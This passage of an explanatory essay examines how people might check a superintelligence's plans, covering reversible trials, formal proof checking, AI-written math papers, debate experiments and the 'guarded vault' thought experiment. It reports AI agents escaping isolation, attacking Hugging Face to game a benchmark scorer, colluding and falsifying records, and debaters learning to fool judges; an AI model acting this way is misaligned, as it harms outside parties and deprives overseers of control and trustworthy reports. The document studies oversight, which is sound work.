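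A superintelligence's plan would probably be one of these harder cases. People would have reason to expect unforeseen benefits, since the machine may have found something valuable that they overlooked, and reason to expect unforeseen harm, since it may not share their aims. Suspending judgement avoids pretending to know how these reasons balance, but people would still have to do something, and refusing the plan also has effects that nobody has thought of. For example, the plastic might be doing harm that no one has noticed, and refusing the plan would let that harm continue.

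People could ignore the unforeseen effects and decide by the effects they can assess. This is reasonable when they know equally little about the unforeseen effects of both options. It is much riskier when one option is to release a new organism into every ocean and the other is to carry on as before, because they would be ignoring the most worrying difference between the options.

### Steps that people can undo

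People who can't settle on a probability may still be able to choose a reversible step. For example, they could try the bacterium in a sealed tank and decide about the sea later. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses a similar problem for AI systems that commit to a strategy. The earlier a system commits, the less time it has had to think of considerations that would have changed its choice.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an unforeseen harm that would cost 1,000, a trial costs 10, and it would reveal the harm nine times out of ten, with no false alarms. Releasing the bacterium now has an expected value of about −155. If people run the trial and release the bacterium only if nothing goes wrong, the expected value is:

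0.8 × 56 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 10 = 14.8

This is better than either releasing it now or never releasing it. The trial can also reveal a harm that nobody had thought of, because someone can see the tank's plastic pipes dissolving even if her list of possible harms didn't include pipes.

The result depends heavily on how likely the trial is to reveal the harm. If it would do so only half the time, a trial in which nothing went wrong would still leave an 11 per cent chance of harm. That is too high to justify the release, so running the trial would be a waste, since people shouldn't go ahead whatever it showed. People can't know how often a trial would reveal a harm they haven't thought of, and some harms take too long to appear in one. Early industrialists could have run a factory for ten years without seeing any sign that its smoke would change the climate.

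Small steps can also be irreversible. In 1935, Australians released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native animals that tried to eat them, and spread across the north of the country. Releasing a tenth as many would probably have made little difference, because the toads would still have multiplied. Similarly, whether the bacterium can survive outside the tank matters much more than the size of the first batch.

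Waiting can also do harm. A five-year trial is a poor choice for a treatment that would save a million lives a year, unless people think the unforeseen harm could be even worse. This is a reason to weigh the harm of delay against the risk each time, rather than always insisting on reversible steps.

A series of steps may be hard to undo even if people could have undone each one when they took it. A hospital might let a superintelligence take over its staff rota, then its pharmacy, then its diagnoses, and check after each change that it could still go back. By the time somebody thought of a reason to go back, the staff who knew how to run the hospital without the superintelligence might have left.

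## Checking a plan whose method is not understood

Some plans cannot be tested on a small scale, but people can still read them before anyone carries them out. A superintelligence could describe its plan completely, including every valve setting and temperature. People would then know every step but might still be unable to tell whether the plan would work.

Arbital gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool his house. He would see the point of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, would give him no reason to think it would cool anything. Arbital calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* when it has strategies like this, which people could not recognise in advance as successful even if they knew exactly what the agent would do.

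### Teaching the medieval observer

An air conditioner moves a fluid round a loop of pipe. A pump compresses the fluid while it is a gas, which heats it. The hot gas gives off heat in the outdoor part of the loop and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening into the indoor part, where the pressure is low, so it evaporates and takes heat from the room.

Somebody could explain this to the medieval observer in an afternoon, and he could check it for himself. He could wet his hand and feel it cool as the water evaporated. He could put tinder at the bottom of a closed tube and set it alight by ramming down a plunger, which shows that squeezing air heats it. A water wheel could drive the pump, so he wouldn't need electricity.

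So the observer is ignorant, but he isn't cognitively closed to air conditioning. Arbital's definition covers both ignorance and cognitive closure, because it concerns only what people can recognise with the facts they already have.

When a plan baffles people, they may lack knowledge they could learn, or they may be unable to understand the plan at all. To find out which, they could learn everything they seem to be missing and then try to predict what would happen if part of the plan changed. Someone who understands an air conditioner can predict that it will stop cooling the room if somebody wraps the outdoor pipes in thick blankets. A chimpanzee could watch the machine for years and still be unable to predict this. A superintelligence might be the first to build a device that people, like the chimpanzee, could not understand, even after patient teaching.

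Lessons are less reassuring when the machine gives them, because it could leave something out. Some early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks killed people. Many of their replacements were much safer to breathe, but decades later chemists discovered that these damaged the ozone layer. An observer could fully understand how the cooling works without knowing about either danger.

### A puzzle with 10^30 possible answers

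People can sometimes check a solution without any training. For example, a logic puzzle might have 100 true-or-false variables and 400 conditions, called *clauses*. One clause might require at least one of these to hold: variable 3 is true, variable 17 is false, or variable 58 is true. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all 400 clauses hold.

There are 2^100 ways to assign the values, or about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if somebody gives you a proposed solution, you can check it clause by clause. At ten seconds a clause, this takes a little over an hour, and you don't need to know how anyone found the solution.

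Puzzles like this are examples of the *satisfiability problem*. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, says in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that programs solve them all the time in practice. In the worst case, though, nobody knew how to solve the general problem much faster than by trying all 2^n assignments. Faster methods existed for puzzles with three variables in each clause, like the one above.

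In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have found a method that is much faster still for puzzles whose clauses have a fixed length. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, Williams helps lead an outside group that will verify the proof. Even if the claim is right, the time needed to find a solution may still grow much faster than the time needed to check one.

How easy it is to check a claim also depends on what is claimed. A machine can show that the puzzle has a solution by producing one, but it may have no equally short proof that no solution exists, and people can't try 10^30 assignments to confirm it. A claim that a plan has no harmful side effects is more like a claim that no solution exists, because it concerns everything that might happen.

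### Twenty glasses of cola

People can check some of these harder claims by asking questions that a liar could answer only by luck. Suppose a friend says she can tell apart two brands of cola that taste identical to you. You toss a coin where she can't see it, pour one brand or the other depending on how it lands, and ask her which it is. If she can't tell them apart, she has an even chance of being right each time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

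Suppose a friend says she can tell two colas apart, and you toss a coin to decide which one to pour each time. Twenty right answers would be excellent evidence that she can tell which you poured, but you still wouldn't know how. She might taste a difference in sweetness, or she might have noticed that you smile when you pour your favourite. The test works only if the coin toss stays secret, which is easy enough with a friend, but a superintelligence might work out the result from your face or voice.

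The taste test is a simple *interactive proof*, an exchange in which a verifier asks partly random questions and a prover answers them. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that such exchanges can settle a very wide range of mathematical claims, including the claim that a logic puzzle has no solution. The verifier needs only modest computing power, however powerful the prover is, and has only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim.

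Real verifiers make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person who questions a language model as the verifier in an interactive proof. Its guarantees are based on two error rates in each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

In the taste test, a guesser gets each round right half the time. If you write down the wrong brand in one round out of ten on average, a friend who can tell the brands apart will get a perfect score over 20 rounds only about 12 per cent of the time. If you instead accept any score of 16 or more, she will pass about 96 per cent of the time, and a guesser about 0.6 per cent.

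To use this method on a plan, people would need to turn the claim that the plan is good into questions with right answers that a dishonest machine couldn't predict. Nobody knows how to do that for most plans.

### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians already rely on machines to check results that few people understand. A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from what came before. Gonthier used one to check a proof of the four-colour theorem. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step obeys fixed rules.

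Lean also lets users write "sorry" to fill a gap they mean to come back to, so people have to check that a finished proof contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms of its own. The kernel might contain a bug, but people can guard against that by running the proof through other checkers. Lean's website lists a public benchmark for these checkers.

Checking a formal proof takes little work compared with finding it, though writing it can take a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

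Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 4 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. A reader who didn't know this convention would misread the formula and think the answer should be −1.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers do this for their own papers. The Lean version of one paper was about 26,000 lines long, but the system linked each assumption in a theorem to the matching assumption in the paper, so the authors could compare the two without reading the Lean proofs. In another of their papers, the system refuted two minor results that they could not repair.

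A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the English proof it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a bad proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The bad proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the English proof was sound.

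Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five and proves its result in a different way. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that no program could reliably translate every mathematical text faithfully, and they prove that this task is in general even harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this general limit doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation.

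According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people can rely on the theorem and still be misled about the method, because the explanation they read describes a different proof from the one Lean checked.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

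On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results in this work had a proof machine-checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have not been verified in Lean.

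OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

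Human checking has been slower. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

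Nobody has published a count of how many of the manuscripts mathematicians can follow, and individual reports vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

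The most detailed account concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many problems are very hard to find. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the conjecture and comes with a Lean proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the new proofs. He also published the messages his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, sent him while trying to read the manuscript. She is a computer scientist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years.

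Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the main properties of one part of the construction, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She described the central idea, a new kind of code with a recursive construction, as "some alien craziness".

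But on her first evening with the proof, she could already describe the sort of object it used, and she expected to learn from it. Most of her complaints are about the writing, and a clearer version would fix them. This is poor evidence that people are cognitively closed to the proof, though one evening is also too short to show that they aren't.

Experts had more time with an earlier collection of ten results, which OpenAI published in August 2026 in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Scientific American reported that specialists who went through it in the following days found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those proofs therefore depended at least partly on ideas that people had already had.

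Sometimes mathematicians can't follow a proof simply because they don't have access to it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until then, other people can't tell whether they could understand it.

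### When nobody can state what success means

The Unique Games Conjecture had an agreed formal statement long before anyone claimed to have proved it, but there is no such statement of what it would mean for a plan to go well. For the plastic-eating bacterium, people could model the sea with equations and ask for a Lean proof that the plastic will decline under those equations. But if the equations leave out undersea cables, the bacterium could destroy the cables even if the theorem is true.

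Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people could not rely on checking the plans that matter most, by which he meant plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a machine that would kill everyone. He claimed that no plan an AI produced could both do this and be checked by people before they used it, because the AI would consider options that people had never thought of, and the plan would take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand.

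Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought this claim was probably wrong and stated much too confidently. In his view, experience in almost every field of research and development shows that evaluating an idea is far easier than inventing it. He also disliked the assumption that everything depends on a single decisive act, since AI systems could help in many smaller ways, such as contributing to AI safety research.

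There is some evidence from language models that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of a set of problems were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time when judging whether a solution was correct. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 60 to 74 per cent of the time.

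People also have advantages in research and development that they might not have with a superintelligence. Engineers usually test an idea before they depend on it, and their colleagues are rarely trying to get a bad idea past them. Suppose reviewers approve only one bad plan in 1,000. This is excellent if the bad plans are honest mistakes. But if a machine can predict what the reviewers will approve and searches through 5,000 bad plans, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one they would approve.

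This supports Yudkowsky's worry about machines that don't share our aims, but it doesn't show that every decisive plan would be uncheckable. Some might have short proofs or stages that people could test separately. Christiano's generalisation doesn't settle the matter either, because even ordinary products can be hard to evaluate, as a dispute about portable air conditioners illustrates. Whether people could check a particular plan depends on how much of it they can test in advance and on whether the machine is trying to fool them.

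### Setting one machine to find another's mistakes

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to check claims that are too hard to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system decides between them. Ideally, each debater points out the other's mistakes, and the judge finds it easier to confirm a mistake than to discover it.

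Having two machines argue opposite sides could save a judge an enormous amount of work. Suppose an argument is a calculation of ten billion steps, each depending only on the result of the one before. One machine defends the final result and the other says it is wrong. The judge asks each of them for the result after five billion steps. If their answers differ, there is a disputed step in the first half; if the answers match, there is one in the second half. The judge keeps halving the range, and after 34 questions only one disputed step is left, which takes a second to check.

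An argument about the real world may not break up so neatly. The debaters might end up disagreeing about whether a bacterium will mutate within 50 years, which the judge can't look up. An honest debater might also know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers have designed versions of debate to reduce the second problem.

A person can instead ask one system for advice, which researchers call *consultancy*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Because the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate as the consultants got stronger. Debate has done better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were weaker when the judge had the same information.

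Elasky and colleagues tested debate in this more difficult case. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of the same model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the argument, and judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones.

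| Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
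| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

Debate helped mostly by making judges better at recognising wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the gpt-oss pair and found that the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. A person who couldn't follow a superintelligence's plan might easily do the same.

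Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening argument, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. The tasks also had definite right answers, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to tasks without such answers.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied human judges as well as AI ones. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants in each part of the study started with a false belief about their topic. Participants in the basic debate condition chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

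The proportion of right answers rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, improves people's judgement.

The debate result is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so its score would have risen by about nine points even if the debate had only led everybody to guess. The percentages appear to correspond to 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 12. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

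Pooling judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the data as group votes, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made only 27.6 per cent of the judgements. These improvements are useful, but a panel that is wrong about one time in three can't be the only safeguard for a plan that nobody can reverse.

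The AI judges varied much more. When the researchers planted no false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be chance, and Gemma, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A company that replaced human judges with a weaker model to save money could therefore make its checking worse.

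Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues mention an experiment in which training models through debate made them more accurate at mathematical reasoning but taught them to fool the judge. Two copies of a superintelligence might share an aim that the judge doesn't, and then neither would have a reason to expose the other.

All these judges faced models that were far from superintelligent. Elasky and colleagues cite work in which Engels and others (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens, using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the other system became stronger.

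## Judging results after the event

After a machine acts, people can look at what happened instead of trying to predict it. To judge the action by its results, they have to notice an effect, trace it to the action, wait for slow effects to appear, and decide whether the outcome is good. Researchers do all of this for drugs in clinical trials, which they can run without knowing how a drug works, as they did with metformin.

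| Step | What people need | How a drug trial provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A measurement that changes when the thing they care about changes | Doctors record every heart attack |
| Tracing | Something to compare the result with | Half the patients, chosen at random, get a dummy pill |
| Waiting | Enough time for slow effects to appear | Researchers follow the patients for years |
| Valuing | A view about which outcomes are better | Almost nobody wants a heart attack |

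Suppose 500 patients take the drug and 500 take the dummy pill, and over five years 36 people in the first group and 60 in the second have heart attacks. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 100. This calculation does not depend on what the drug does inside the body.

Many of a superintelligence's actions would be harder to test than a drug, because there is only one ocean and one world economy. Each step can also fail for its own reasons, even with a machine much simpler than a superintelligence.

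### An air conditioner with 4.7 stars

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth looked for the best-rated new air conditioner on Amazon and found a portable one with an average of 4.7 stars out of five. He argued in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that it had a serious flaw its buyers had missed.

A single-hose portable air conditioner uses some of the room's air to carry heat out of the window. Outdoor air then seeps into the house to replace it, and on a hot day that air is warm. A second hose would prevent this by supplying the machine with outdoor air instead. Only four of the 104 reviews gave the machine one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the warm air. Buyers could feel cool air in front of the machine and had no reason to blame it for heat in the rest of the house. He added that waiting wouldn't help, since people who hadn't noticed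 the problem wouldn't notice it after a few years.

Paul Christiano, who has argued that checking ideas is much easier than inventing them, replied that the loss was modest. Each cubic metre of air that leaves through the hose removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The air that replaces it brings heat back in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. So the fraction of the cooling that the machine wastes is roughly:

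(outdoor temperature − room temperature) / (exhaust temperature − room temperature)

If it is 32°C outdoors and 27°C in the room, and the exhaust is at 54°C, a one-hose air conditioner wastes 5/27 of its cooling, or about 19 per cent. Christiano estimated 25 to 30 per cent for typical use. He also pointed to official efficiency ratings and to tests by the review site Wirecutter, which had found little difference between one hose and two.

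Both measurements turned out to have gaps. Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, where the air is coolest. The official rating gave 80 per cent of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 1.6°C warmer than the room, so the air seeping in hardly affected the result.

Wentworth decided to add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his one-hose air conditioner. In *Preregistration* (2022), he committed in advance to measuring how much cooler the room was than the outdoors. He was about 90 per cent confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33 to 43 per cent.

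*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that both were wrong:

| Fan | Room cooler than outdoors by, one hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.4°C | 12.6°C | 10% |
| High | 10.4°C | 12.3°C | 19% |

But the room was also 7.3°C cooler than the outdoors when the machine was off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so most of the difference in every test did not come from the air conditioner. Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. By this measure, on the high fan setting, one hose cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses cooled it by 2.8°C, twice as much. But he had chosen the measure after seeing the data, and he warned readers to be suspicious of it.

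Another reasonable correction is to subtract 7.3°C from every entry in the table, which gives an increase of about 60 per cent on the high setting and 30 per cent on the low one. Depending on the correction, the same temperature readings can give answers from 10 to 100 per cent, even though everyone in the argument understood the machine. Christiano said the test hardly changed his mind, though he raised his estimate of the waste to 35 or 40 per cent after another commenter pointed out the effect of humidity.

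Other critics thought Wentworth was wrong about what buyers wanted. One noted that even a single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 19°C on a hot day, which is as cool as most people would want. Another checked a large Dutch online shop and found that only three of its 694 portable models had two hoses. He suggested that single-hose models suit people who need cooling for a few days a year and don't care much about efficiency. Wentworth answered that a second hose costs at most $20, on a $300 to $500 machine.

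The dispute shows that thousands of satisfied customers can miss something that a person with thermometers could look for. It is much weaker evidence that they would miss a disaster. Wentworth admits that he picked the example because it suited his case, and that hidden flaws in ordinary products become obvious once they are bad enough. Understanding how a device works makes its flaws easier to notice, though it isn't strictly necessary. Wentworth thought of measuring the rest of the room because he knew where the warm air came from. People might not know what to measure when judging a superintelligence's device.

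### The guarded vault

Wentworth thinks AI will be worse than ordinary industry in this respect, because a very capable system that people reward for good-looking results will put its effort into how the results look. Christiano and two colleagues made the problem more precise with a thought experiment in their 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge".

Suppose a machine guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the locks and traps, while the owner watches through a camera. Developers train the machine by rewarding it whenever the camera still shows the diamond at the end of the day. Stopping thieves earns the reward, but so does letting a thief take the diamond and leave a good photograph of it in front of the lens. If the machine's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, he can't tell which happened. He could add more cameras and a set of scales. That would rule out the photograph,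 but the machine would still be rewarded for any plan that produced the right images and weight, whether or not the diamond was there.

The owner might instead ask the machine whether the diamond is still there, since a machine that arranged the theft should have the information. He could train it to answer correctly using cases where he knows the truth. But it would get perfect marks in training whether it learned to report what has happened to the diamond or what the owner would conclude from his instruments. These answers differ only when the instruments mislead him, and in those cases he can't tell which answer is correct.

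Christiano and his colleagues looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and didn't find one. That doesn't mean a real machine would learn the bad habit. The owner could also open the vault and pick up the diamond, an easy check that the story leaves out.

Measurements like that have exposed real deceptions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and found that one emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. They didn't know about the software, but they caught the problem because they took a measurement that its designers hadn't prepared for. A superintelligence would presumably prepare for more of these measurements, and some outcomes, such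 as a fair legal system, can't be checked as directly as by opening the vault.

### Seven hundred agents and a mistaken belief

Suppose that five years after the plastic-eating bacterium is released, people notice that fish catches have fallen. The cause might be the bacterium, overfishing or warmer water. If people had released the bacterium in only one sea, they could compare that sea with the others. Once it has spread everywhere, they have no unaffected sea to compare and must reconstruct what happened from whatever records exist.

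In July 2026, investigators had to assess a large, unforeseen action after the event. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) on a benchmark of computer-security problems. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from outside systems, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

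The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for clues that would help them trick the scorer into passing them.

The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours of making contact with each other. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answers improperly, so they didn't rely on it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the simple form of cheating would have worked. Much of the effort that led to the attack therefore went into getting around a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew the agents' goal and the true facts about the scorer, but not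 what the agents believed about it, would have struggled to understand what they did.

The investigators could work this out because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway because they thought it would help the shared project and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why a model acts, but the agents' messages fit this explanation. On 10 July, the day before the main attack, most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

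The reconstruction has some serious gaps:

- **The records were incomplete.** The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.
- **Some agents had falsified their records.** The investigators found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of them looked like small tests, but a more skilful alteration would have been harder to spot.
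- **People couldn't read it all.** Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data. Another summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.
- **The analyst had a possible conflict of interest.** The model that did this analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also running about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have caught it.

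They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They were not asked to find out how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to answer such questions, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

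Still, people largely understood within weeks an action that OpenAI hadn't planned for, which suggests that people can come to understand an action nobody foresaw. But the investigators had advantages they might not have with a superintelligence. The agents wrote down their reasoning, mostly in English, they had ordinary goals such as passing a test, and they hadn't managed to erase their tracks. The incident lasted about five days, and the investigators say they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler one.

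### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose 300 patients have received a superintelligence's new treatment and none has come to harm. If the risk to each patient is *p*, and what happens to one has no bearing on what happens to another, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)^300

If the risk of failure is 1 per cent per trial, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A clean record would therefore occur less than one time in 20 if the risk were 1 per cent or more, so statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about 1 per cent. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

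This record is useful but limited evidence. It is still compatible with a risk of 0.9 per cent, and at that rate about 9,000 people would be harmed if a million had the treatment. To bring the upper limit on the risk down to one in a million, doctors would need about three million patients with no cases.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. If all 300 patients got their doses from one unusually pure batch, their results are weak evidence about the next batch. If a machine behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind won't show how it will behave in later use.

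A record without harm is evidence only about harms that have had time to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. A 1953 trial found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare cancer of the vagina. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the mothers of 32 other women born at about the same time had. A trial that ended at birth could not have found this, however many patients it included.

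The Boston doctors traced the cancers to DES without knowing how the drug caused them, but the rarity of the disease helped them. If DES had instead slightly increased a common illness, such as heart disease, people might never have made the connection.

The harm was also of a kind that nobody had been looking for, since it affected the patients' children. The figure of 1 per cent applies only to harms that somebody would have recorded. (The Good-Turing estimate can give the chance of meeting a new kind of harm, but only while the machine and its tasks stay much the same.)

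How long people should wait before judging an action's results depends on how long its slowest serious effect takes to appear, and if they don't understand the method, they may have no idea how long that could be. Damage may also become permanent while they wait, unless they can undo the step they are observing.

### Ants, anteaters and spaceships

Even when people know exactly what happened, they still have to decide whether it was good. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could do this if the gap between them and a superintelligence were as wide as the gap between ants and humans. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by these humans, who are supposed to do what the ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it.

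In one memoir, the humans greatly enjoy killing anteaters, so they farm them across much of the land and drop them beside ant colonies to make sure there are always more to kill. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer suggests that people might similarly never be able to know "what hit us".

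An ant wouldn't need the concept of a farm to object to the outcome. If ants could count, they could compare deaths in colonies that humans looked after with deaths in colonies left alone, and they would find that the humans were making things worse. They couldn't work out why, so their problem is more in tracing the cause of the harm than in recognizing it as bad.

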